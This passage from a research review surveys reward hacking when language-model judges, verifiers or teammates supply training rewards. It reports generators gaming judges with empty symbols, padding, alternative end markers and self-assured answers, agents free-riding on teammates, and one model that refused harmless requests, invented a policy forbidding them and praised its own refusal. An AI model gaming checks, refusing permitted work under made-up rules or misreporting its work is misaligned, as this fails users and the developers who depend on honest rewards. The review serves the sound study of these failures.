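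The off-the-shelf judge was also vulnerable to answers that no person would mistake for a solution, such as a lone bracket. When Huang and colleagues tried such tricks directly, it accepted 24% of answers made of empty symbols, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version. The generator had not exploited this weakness when trained with that judge, perhaps because it was too weak to find the trick. A third judge, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of trick answer, and its reward in training stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

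For open-ended work, some developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered met. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics for evaluation only.

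Every 25 iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues collected the criteria that the training judge newly credited and calculated the exploitation rate, which is the weighted share of those credits that all three panel models reject. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the panel rejected most of the apparent progress. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in medicine about as much as the 7-billion-parameter generator did. Each configuration had only one training run.

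The judge's errors were mundane. It gave full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted something that was merely on topic. In the counting problem, a criterion might require the answer to notice that multiples of 15 are counted twice and to subtract the duplicates. An answer that mentions the overlap but still ends in 53 meets only half of that criterion, but a lenient judge gives it full credit. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. This suggests that different judges make similar kinds of errors, although both of these come from OpenAI.

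A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would not have solved the whole problem. After training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding.

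Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's reward kept rising to the end, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training.

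### A trick that fooled the reference judge

A panel of stronger models is a good check only if the generator can't fool the panel too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Yale and Meta, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where the generator could. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a strong model's grades as ground truth. GPT-OSS-120B graded about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce the grades. Some judges output only the grade, while others reasoned first, having learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning.

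All the generators trained with non-reasoning judges ended up gaming them. Most eventually received the top grade from their own judge, while their grades from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the decline but did not prevent it. xVerify doesn't write out its reasoning either, but it may be more robust because it compares answers with a key, while these judges had to grade open-ended work without one.

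Training with reasoning judges appeared to succeed. The grades GPT-OSS-120B gave rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one generator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found it had stopped doing the task. It declined harmless requests, invented a policy that forbade them, and added text that assessed the refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. GPT-OSS-120B still gave such outputs high grades after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the pattern. Self-praise also appeared in a large training run.

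The same generator scored 89.6% in creative writing on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. That was slightly above DeepSeek-R1's score. The two generators based on Qwen models did not reach that level.

The trick worked on a judge of 4 billion parameters, on GPT-OSS-120B and on GPT-4.1, so it didn't depend on a weakness unique to one judge. But the three are related, since the small judge was trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that imitation stage, the generators could fool only the judges they were trained with. The small judge had probably acquired GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the generator was trained against a close copy of the model that would later evaluate it.

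GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong judge in the rubric experiment, where exploitation showed no upward trend. The medical results in that experiment run only to about step 450, well before this trick became common. The comparison is rough because steps differ in size between experiments, but an exploitation rate that is stable at step 450 could still rise by step 1,000.

### Models judged by themselves

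Developers can do without a separate judge by having the generator's own model grade the work. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the model judged the results. It was shown only the question and the final expression, so it never saw any persuasive commentary.

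The outcome depended on the judge's instructions. With three of the four versions, the generator learned to write wrong expressions that the judge accepted, and its reward diverged from its true score. With the fourth and most explicit version, training closely matched a run scored by a formal checker, and both runs gained about 20% over the baseline. GPT-4o was less sensitive to wording as a judge. With it, a different generator improved from 50% to 67% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest on which GPT-4o scores 42%.

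These are real successes, and they come from tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. But Simonds and colleagues still relied on ground truth to develop the fourth version. They revised the instructions to reduce false acceptances, which they could count only because a program can check Countdown answers. On a task with no checker, the reward would have risen under all four versions, and they would have had no way to tell which one was sound.

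*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses one model, with the same current weights, as both generator and judge. After the model writes a solution, it is asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". Qwen3-4B-Base started at about 30% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and soon passed 90%. Over six trials, its accuracy closely tracked that of a run rewarded from the answer key.

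Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. Eventually accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the answer many times and offering empty assurances that it must be right. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer yes to whatever a question proposes.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 steps of training with a judge that had no reference answers raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. The judge's verdicts were clearly informative, but 100 steps may be too few to reveal gaming, which appeared only after about 450 iterations in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

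### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested self-judging on problems that the model usually gets wrong. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and then judged them without the answer key. Zhou then trained the model to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected for the same question. To measure accuracy, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 test questions against the known answers, which were never used in training.

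Over two rounds of training, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was about 51 percentage points before training, because the judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers, and training widened it by 23 points to about 74. In a control run, Zhou kept the algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. The gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge's verdicts, not the training method, caused the widening.

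The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. They did not rely on padding or odd symbols, so they resemble a plausible derivation of 53 more than a stray bracket.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, by switching off the model's usual reasoning and requiring a fixed answer format. This matters a great deal for the size of the effect. Let A be accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge–truth gap is then

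- gap = (1 − A)·F − A·M

which can never exceed 1 − A, the share of answers that are wrong. With reasoning switched on, the same model had an accuracy of 84% on a related set of problems, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and in the single run it was 9. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were far fewer of them. The figures of 94% accepted and 20% correct are therefore a warning about tasks where the generator usually fails, not an estimate for ordinary training.

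Even with the reasoning suppressed, inflation did not occur in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a setup is safe.

### One judge's quirks or errors that most judges accept

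Zhou tested what the Qwen generator had learned by showing its answers to judges that were not used in the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted. Its last row counts only answers that Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama (a Meta model) all accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
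| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| All three families | 44% | 55% |

Part of what the generator learned seems to work on judges in general, and part mainly on the Qwen family. Acceptance by the larger Qwen models rose by 20 to 25 points, almost as much as for the generator's own judge, Qwen3-4B. Acceptance by Llama rose by only 9 points. Gemma's rise of 16 points is harder to interpret, since Gemma already accepted most wrong answers and had little room to rise. These increases would not have occurred if the generator had found only Qwen3-4B's quirks, and they should have been about equal if it had found only errors that all judges miss.

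The 55% figure for the strict ensemble comes from the most favourable of three runs, and the average was 65%. Most of this is due to the leniency of the individual judges. In the run shown, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, with the same individual error rates, all three would have accepted about 497, so their errors overlap moderately more than chance would predict.

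The problem got worse when the generator was rewarded only if all three judges accepted its answer. Joint acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. This is probably because exploiting one judge's quirks no longer earns a reward, so training favours errors that all three accept, and an outside judge accepts those too. Similarly, when Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four evaluators from different families, the reward curve became smoother but accuracy still collapsed.

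All the judges in these two ensembles were fairly small open models, and an error they share may be obvious to a better model. In the rubric experiment, the panel of three much stronger models unanimously rejected most of the new credits that GPT-4o-mini gave late in training. Disagreement from a stronger outside judge is therefore good evidence of gaming, but agreement is much weaker evidence of quality. The invented policies, for example, fooled GPT-OSS-120B.

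### Judges that commit to an answer first

Zhou also tried to make the judge more reliable without changing the model. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain did little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a sample of 128 questions. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut that rate to 1.2%, even though it could see the generator's answer throughout.

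Zhou describes the ordinary judge as anchored. Shown the answer 53, it tends to arrive at 53 in its own calculation and approve. A "de-anchored" judge writes down its own answer, 47, before comparing the two, so the mismatch is plain. In the strictest version, the judge solves the problem without ever seeing the generator's answer, and the generator gets a reward only if the two answers match. A wrong answer can pass only if the judge makes the same mistake, so the judge can't accept a larger share of wrong answers than its own error rate. As a judge, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so it could accept at most 7% of wrong answers, and it accepted about 1%.

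When Zhou used this blind judge as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The generator no longer learned to mislead, but its accuracy barely changed. Two rounds of training on a few hundred questions may have been too little to improve it, since even rewards from the answer key had added only 3 points.

The suppressed reasoning also makes this remedy look stronger than it usually would be. The generator was right 20% of the time, while the same model acting as judge was right 93% of the time. A generator working at full ability would face a judge no better than itself. Zhou's test on programming problems gives some idea of how the remedy would perform then. Without any training, a judge picked its favourite of 16 programs, and Zhou compared its verdicts with hidden tests. Making an 8-billion-parameter judge commit to a solution first reduced the judge–truth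 gap from 38 to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

A blind judge in effect writes an answer key with some mistakes. The generator can't persuade the judge, because the judge never sees the generator's work. For the same reason, the method needs answers that a program can match, so it offers no obvious help with essays or research plans.

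### Rewarding agreement

A model can also produce such a key by voting. It answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the key, and each sample that matches the key receives a reward of 1. No judge reads the answers here either, but the key comes from the generator itself, and a short proof shows the consequences.

Let p be the probability of the generator's most common answer to a question, and suppose the number of samples is large enough that this answer always wins the vote. Suppose also that each round of training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the previous round's model. The solution to that problem is to multiply the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The winning answer gets a factor of e^(1/β) and every other answer a factor of 1. The odds of the winning answer, p/(1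 − p), therefore grow by the factor e^(1/β) in every round, and after k rounds

- odds = e^(k/β) · p/(1 − p)

The odds grow without limit, so the probability approaches 1. This argument doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If a generator initially gives the answer 53 with a probability of 60% and each round doubles the odds, that probability rises to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96% over four rounds.

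He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this result in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They also tested a range of rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, including rewards for confidence. In every case performance rose and then fell, and the timing depended mainly on the starting model, not on the details of the method. They found early signs that a model can improve for longer if it checks solutions on tasks where checking is easier than solving, which fits the Countdown result.

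The proof explains the rise in accuracy, because on questions where the most common answer is right, the rarer wrong answers disappear. It does not explain the later fall. If questions did not affect one another, accuracy would climb to the share of questions whose most common answer was right at the start, and stay there. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the fall to the weights that all questions share, since an update that strengthens an answer to one question also shifts the answers to others. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to every problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that answering "0" to everything would satisfy a majority vote perfectly. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* reports that removing the part of the update common to all questions eliminated the collapse, and restoring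 it brought the collapse back. Larger training sets made the collapse worse, which agrees with the finding of He and colleagues that small ones can avoid it.

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) changed one part of this scheme by training two or more models with no shared weights and rewarding each for matching *another* model's most common answer. The models improved by 3.0% to 7.9% on average across seven benchmarks, without any correct answers in the reward. In the same comparison, self-voting became unstable and collapsed, while the new method stayed stable. This is the best counterexample so far to the idea that training without ground truth must end in gaming the reward.

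A two-answer case suggests how it works. Suppose model A answers 47 with probability 90%, and model B answers 53 with probability 60%. Each model's vote pulls the other toward its own answer. B's majority is smaller, so it flips first, and then both models pull each other toward 47. The pair settles on the more confident model's answer, which helps if that model is usually right. If both start with a majority for the wrong answer, 53, they reinforce the mistake as a single model would.

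The method therefore depends on models that make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that, before training, models from different families shared fewer errors than models from the same family. Same-family pairs also came to agree quickly during training, after which each had little left to correct in the other.

Co-RL shows that a generator can learn without known answers in the reward, but it doesn't show that a judge that reads the generator's work is safe. Each model receives only the question, as Zhou's blind judge does, so persuasive writing can't increase the reward. The models could still collude in principle, since both are rewarded whenever they agree, even on an empty answer.

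### Mixing in a few known answers

For tasks where the judge does have to read the work, Rentschler and Roberts tested a remedy that doesn't require a full answer key. They showed the evaluator the true answer to a small fraction of the training questions before asking it whether the solution was correct, and left it to judge the rest without help, as before. When the evaluator saw the true answer to 10% of questions, accuracy stayed stable through the long training run that had previously ended in collapse. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

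It is surprising that so few answers are enough, and Rentschler and Roberts suggest only that these answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The form of the reward may also help. Because the reward is a logarithm, a confident "No" lowers it far more than a slightly more confident "Yes" raises it. If the evaluator doesn't have the true answer and gives one solution a 90% chance of being correct and another 99%, the rewards differ by about 0.1. If it has the true answer and gives a wrong solution 0.1% and a correct one 99%, they differ by about 6.9. One such question in a hundred then produces a difference about three-quarters as large as the other 99 combined. A reward of 0 or 1 would not give that question so much weight, so the 1% result may not carry over to judges that only accept or reject.

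The remedy resembles the audits that Moya and colleagues tested, but with far fewer checks than their one in four. Both rely on the generator not knowing which answers will be checked. Here, the generator could not tell which questions came with a known answer, so empty assurances risked a heavy penalty on any question. In practice, the questions with known answers may be recognisably different, such as arithmetic problems among requests for advice. A generator could then learn to be accurate in arithmetic and merely persuasive in its advice. The experiment did not test this case, because all its questions came from GSM8K.

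## Generator, verifier and refiner trained on the team's final answer

In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, known answers to a small share of the questions were enough to keep a judge useful. Under arrangement (a), the answer key determines every reward, so the generator earns nothing for the verifier's approval itself. It can still learn odd habits, because its reward depends on how the verifier and refiner use its output.

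### How MALT passes credit back

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple example. The generator, verifier and refiner all start as the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with different instructions. For each training question, the generator writes three drafts, the verifier writes three comments on each draft, and the refiner writes three new answers for each comment. This gives 27 complete attempts per question. A program marks each refined answer 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't.

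A comment's value is the mean mark of the three refinements that followed it. A draft's value is the mean of its three comments' values, which equals the share of its nine refinements that were correct. Outputs with a value above 0.5 count as good, and the rest as bad.

Suppose the generator's draft for the counting problem ends in 53, and the verifier and refiner respond as follows.

| Verifier's comment | Refined answers | Value | Label |
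|---|---|---|---|
| The draft counts multiples of 15 twice | 47, 47, 47 | 1.00 | Good |
| The total looks too high | 47, 47, 53 | 0.67 | Good |
| The draft is correct | 47, 53, 53 | 0.33 | Bad |

Six of the nine refinements are correct, so the draft has a value of 0.67 and counts as good, although its answer is wrong. A correct draft would count as bad if confused comments led the refiner to spoil it five times out of nine. The generator therefore gets credit for drafts that the verifier and refiner can turn into right answers, rather than for drafts that are correct or that the verifier approves of. In the example, the verifier's approving comment lowered the draft's value.

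The verifier's credit depends on the refiner in the same way. A mistaken objection counts as good if it prompts the refiner to redo the sum and get 47. If the refiner solves the problem whatever the comment says, every comment counts as good, including one that approves a wrong draft. Chance also matters, because nine refinements are a small sample. If the refinements were independent, a draft that the partners repair only 40% of the time would still pass the threshold in about 27% of cases.

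Training has two stages, with a separate adapter for each role. In the first, each role learns to imitate its own good outputs. The generator's can include the draft that ends in 53. In the second, the verifier and refiner are trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one for the same input. The verifier might learn to prefer the first comment in the table to the third. Motwani and colleagues left the generator out of this stage because DPO lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 52.25% to 51.25%.

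### What the training improved

Accuracy on MATH rose from 49.50% for the original model to 57.25% for the trained team. On GSM8K it rose from 84.25% to 90.50%, and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 74.50% to 81.50%. Training accounts for only part of these gains, because the trained team took a majority vote over three passes while the original model answered once. An untrained team with the same voting scored 53.50% on MATH, so training added 3.75 points. Without voting, the trained team scored 52.25% and the untrained team 51.75%.

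Motwani and colleagues also measured accuracy after each turn on MATH, using GPT-4 to rate the correctness of each step. Accuracy was 53.50% after the generator, 55.75% after the verifier and 57.25% after the refiner. The original model reached 52.50% with voting, so most of the improvement came in the verifier's and refiner's turns. Rewarding the generator for drafts that the later models could repair had not noticeably damaged its own answers.

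One example shows what the verifier had learned. In a word problem, a boy has two sisters and twice as many brothers, and shares 12 sodas equally among them. The generator's draft counted four siblings instead of six. The untrained verifier repeated the mistake and praised the draft, while the trained one counted again and flagged the error.

### The partner-swap test

To check whether each role's training mattered, Motwani and colleagues replaced one trained member at a time with the original model. The table gives accuracy in percent, and all results use voting.

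| Team | MATH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trained | 57.25 | 90.50 | 81.50 |
| Generator untrained | 54.25 | 87.00 | 78.75 |
| Verifier untrained | 54.50 | 85.75 | 76.75 |
| Refiner untrained | 55.25 | 86.25 | 75.50 |
| All untrained | 53.50 | 87.00 | 79.00 |

Every swap lowered accuracy. The members may have come to depend on one another's habits, so that the refiner, for instance, makes good use only of comments in the trained verifier's style. But an untrained verifier also misses more errors, and any refiner would do worse with it. Because the swap brings in a partner that is both unfamiliar and less skilled, we can't tell from the drop which of the two matters. On MATH, removing the verifier gave 54.75%, about the same as using an untrained one, so the untrained verifier may have been no help.

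The last row of the table is weak evidence of dependence. If training had only made each member more skilled, a team with two trained members should beat a team with none. No team with two trained members did so on GSM8K or CommonsenseQA, and the team with an untrained refiner scored 3.5 points below the fully untrained team on CommonsenseQA. But these differences are not much larger than the noise. Across four runs, the untrained team's score had a standard deviation of 4 points on GSM8K and 2.6 on CommonsenseQA.

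A better test would use a verifier from a separate training run of the same length, which would be equally skilled but unfamiliar to the other agents. A drop in accuracy would then suggest that they depend on the verifier they trained with. Agarwal and colleagues came closer to this test by trying 64 pairings, although all their solvers and auditors came from a single run. Even clear dependence would not amount to gaming, since two people who work well together also do worse with strangers.

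Researchers can measure what a member contributes by changing its message while keeping its partners the same. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) returns to a point in the team's conversation, substitutes another message, and lets the rest of the team run to the end. The difference in final reward is the credit for the original message. MALT's branching tree works on a similar principle, but the amount of text it must generate grows quickly with the number of roles. Three roles with three samples each require 39 pieces of text per question, and five roles would require 363. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* tries to avoid most of this generation by building its comparisons from attempts the team has already sampled.

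Predicting credit with a model also saves computation, but a model that treats each agent separately may miss contributions that matter only in combination. *COSAC* (2026) tests for this problem with a game based on exclusive-or, where the effect of one agent's choice depends entirely on another's.

### Why MALT says little about gaming

Motwani and colleagues took every label from ground truth and collected their data only once, from the untrained models. The generator learned which drafts the original verifier and refiner could repair, and it never trained against the improved verifier. Neither the generator nor the verifier could adapt to new weaknesses in the other.

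We would therefore expect no gaming in MALT even if language models tend to game a judge that rewards them. Its absence is weak evidence about teams whose members adapt to each other over many rounds. Motwani and colleagues mention repeated data collection and online reinforcement learning as possible extensions.

### Members that stop contributing

A reward based on the answer key doesn't ensure that every agent on the team does useful work. Zhang's survey lists five recurring failures of jointly trained teams, including free-riding, in which one agent contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit.

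Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, an existing system in which one agent plans and monitors the solution and another carries out the reasoning. The two agents share weights, and both receive a reward based on the final answer. The researchers found that after training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or merely summarised what the planner had written.

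To measure this, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and used KL divergence to calculate how much its predictions for the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly early in training, then fell almost to zero as the planner took over. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

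In economics, free riders save themselves effort. A language model has no such reason to do less unless the reward penalizes longer work, and ReMA's training rule accidentally had a similar effect by dividing the update from each attempt by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a four-turn attempt both end in the right answer, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short one and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore strengthens the choices made in the short attempt more, and conversations with a lazy agent tend to be short.

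The division gives each turn of a short failure a larger penalty, not a smaller one as the paper says, so the bias toward short conversations must come from the successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is probably also incomplete, since removing the division reduced the laziness without eliminating it.

Their own system, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two rewards, one for messages that influence the next step and one for discarding earlier work when that helps the final answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 58.4% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for an agent trained alone. Restoring the division lowered the score on one benchmark, AMC23, by 7.5 points, and removing the influence reward lowered it by 10. Influence is only a proxy for usefulness, because a confidently wrong message can be very influential, but the reward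 for the final answer limits the risk of rewarding such messages.

Agents that share a reward do not always free-ride. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of up to nine agents, all using the same 120-billion-parameter model, and gave every agent the same credit for the team's result. Over 200 training steps, average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of attempts in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. The teams worked under a time limit, so they could finish more by dividing the work than by leaving agents idle. They also lost reward for hiring fewer agents than their budget allowed.

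These results show more interaction, but not that every agent was useful. Eight independent attempts followed by a selection step achieved similar average scores but took longer. *Avalon-M1* only partly fits arrangement (a), because another language model graded the tasks that used rubrics.

### MAPoRL and its learned verifier

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) puts a learned verifier back into the reward. Several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own over two or three rounds. The verifier scores each answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the reward, an agent's credit for an answer is the average of that answer's score and the team's mean score in each later round. If a first answer scores 0.2 and the team then averages 0.8 and 0.9, the agent that wrote it receives 0.63. As in MALT, a poor draft can earn credit by leading to better answers,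 but here the learned verifier's scores determine which answers count as better.

Park and colleagues trained the verifier beforehand on correctness labels. For the maths task, they had the verifier's base model write 100 solutions to each of 7,463 GSM8K questions. They used 20 correct and 20 incorrect solutions per question, generating more where necessary, and trained the verifier to predict from any part of a solution whether the final answer would be right. It was 91% accurate on GSM8K and 92% accurate on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. They then trained the agents on different questions to make them less likely to overfit to the verifier.

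Optional bonuses reward persuasion and good revisions. An agent with a correct answer gains if the majority then changes from wrong to right, and loses if the majority changes from right to wrong. Another bonus, β₀, is meant to reward mistakes that contain a useful idea. It goes to an agent whose own answer was wrong when the majority then becomes right. Park and colleagues tested β₀ = 2 with no matching bonus for correct answers, which could make a useful mistake worth more than a correct answer, whose verifier score is at most 1. The persuasion bonuses had little effect, changing the net share of helpful shifts in the majority by less than 0.3 percentage points.

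Gaming occurred even though the verifier was accurate. The agents first learned to give very short answers with little reasoning. When Park and colleagues penalised answers under 50 tokens, some agents got around the penalty by using alternative end markers, and on ANLI they padded their answers with meaningless text. Other agents repeated short sequences of tokens or added stray text after the final answer. The researchers added a penalty for each trick and, for ANLI, a separate check that the answer contained real reasoning. They report that these measures greatly reduced the gaming.

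Most of these tricks seem to exploit quirks of one verifier, as in the experiment where a fine-tuned judge accepted long runs of nonsense. The MAPoRL verifier learned from its base model's ordinary solutions, which would not have taught it to reject such text. Its 91% accuracy applied to the kind of answer the agents wrote before training. The added penalties cover only tricks the researchers noticed.

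The agents nevertheless learned something useful. After training on ANLI alone, a team's third-round accuracy on GSM8K was 72.0%, compared with 64.0% for an untrained team. Training on GSM8K raised accuracy on ANLI from 46.8% to 50.7%. Accuracy was measured against known answers on a task outside the training data, so tricks that fool the verifier can't explain these gains. But the agents may have learned partly to use the verifier, because their instructions included its score for each earlier answer. A team could improve just by moving toward high-scoring answers.

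*MARTI* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) borrowed the idea of rewarding improvement between rounds but used rules to check maths answers. In a debate between two agents, removing the improvement bonus lowered average accuracy from 45.6% to 36.6%. The paper suggests that rewards based only on outcomes are more prone to instability and reward hacking. Either problem could explain the drop, but the result doesn't show that any agent exploited the checker.

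### A student project with a weaker judge

In a 2026 course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Andrew Park, a Stanford student unconnected with the MAPoRL paper, trained a team of agents with a judge weaker than the team. Three 8-billion-parameter agents discussed programming problems in a chat they were told was private. A frozen 3-billion-parameter judge read the chat and the final code and gave a score from 0 to 1, which was the only reward. Unit tests measured whether the code worked but did not affect training, so this is arrangement (c) applied to a team.

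Park compared three ways to divide the reward. Under shared credit, every agent received the judge's full score. Under direct grading, the judge also scored each agent's contribution. Under counterfactual credit, an agent received the difference between the team's original score and its score after Park resampled that agent's contribution. The table shows results on 50 held-out problems after 240 training steps, averaged over five runs.

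| Credit rule | Judge's score | Tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Team, shared credit | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Team, direct grading | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Park concludes that counterfactual credit nearly eliminates gaming. The teams' gaps differ strikingly, but they don't measure gaming alone, because the judge was lenient with anything that looked like a solution. Across all runs, it gave failing code an average score of 0.61 and passing code 0.73. At those rates, a team that solved half its problems would have a gap of 0.17 without learning to game the judge. Growing exploitation should also have widened the gap over time, but under direct grading it fell from 0.31 at step 120, when the held-out tests start, to 0.25 at step 240.

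It is also unclear why counterfactual credit would help. COMA, the method it comes from, subtracts a baseline to reduce noise, which leaves the average direction of training unchanged. A team trained that way should still move toward outputs the judge scores highly. Park's version instead multiplies each agent's credit by the team's adjusted reward. If an agent lowers the score in a below-average attempt, its credit and the team's adjusted reward are both negative, so their product is positive and the update reinforces what the agent did. The team trained with Park's version may have passed more tests partly because it optimised the judge's score less effectively.

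Park tested for free-riding with a partner swap, replacing one trained team member with the original model. The judge's score changed by no more than 0.03, which Park takes as a sign of little free-riding. A change that small suggests that no single agent was responsible for most of the team's performance, but replacing an agent that contributed nothing would also barely change the score. In the single-agent runs, the same swap apparently raised the judge's score by 0.16, so training there had not even taught the agent to score well with the judge.

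## Experiments in which the verifier learns alongside the generator

MAPoRL's verifier never changed during training, so each trick its agents found kept working until the researchers penalised it by hand. A verifier that keeps training alongside the generator might learn to stop rewarding new tricks as they appear, but its own training can also go wrong. Most experiments that train both use some form of arrangement (b), in which known answers determine the verifier's reward and often part of the generator's.

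### A reward model that keeps learning

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen judge with one that keeps learning. They trained two small generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on 10,000 maths problems. The judge, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, scores each solution between 0 and 1, using the question and the reference answer.

In the learning version, every training step also updates the judge on pairs of solutions. The good solution in each pair is one that the generator wrote and a rule-based checker accepted. A language model makes the bad one by rewriting the good one to end in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong. For example, given a solution that reaches 47 in the counting problem, the language model might ignore the overlap and end in 53. The update widens the gap between the judge's scores for the two solutions.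 The checker is suited to picking good solutions because the ones it accepts are usually correct. In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, although it also rejected 204 correct ones.

The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, in percent.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
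| Frozen judge | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Judge updated in training | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the frozen judge, the Qwen generator's reward jumped to nearly 1 at around step 120, while its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52%. The generator had learned to fool the judge, even though the judge could see the correct answer. With the updated judge, accuracy kept improving.

It is less clear why the updates worked. The judge's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed at about 89.7% throughout, so it had not become better at judging ordinary solutions. The updates also didn't directly teach it to reject the generator's tricks, because all the wrong solutions it trained on came from the rewriting model. The good solutions may have kept the judge familiar with the generator's current style of correct work, or any judge that keeps changing may be harder to exploit than a fixed one. Updating the judge with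 solutions from an old version of the generator would help to separate these explanations.

The practical gain is small, since the rule-based checker alone came within about half a point of the updated judge, and updating the judge requires that checker at every step. *Cooper* is good evidence that fresh correctness labels can keep a learned judge usable, but it tested this on a task where developers barely need one.

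### Judges that go out of date

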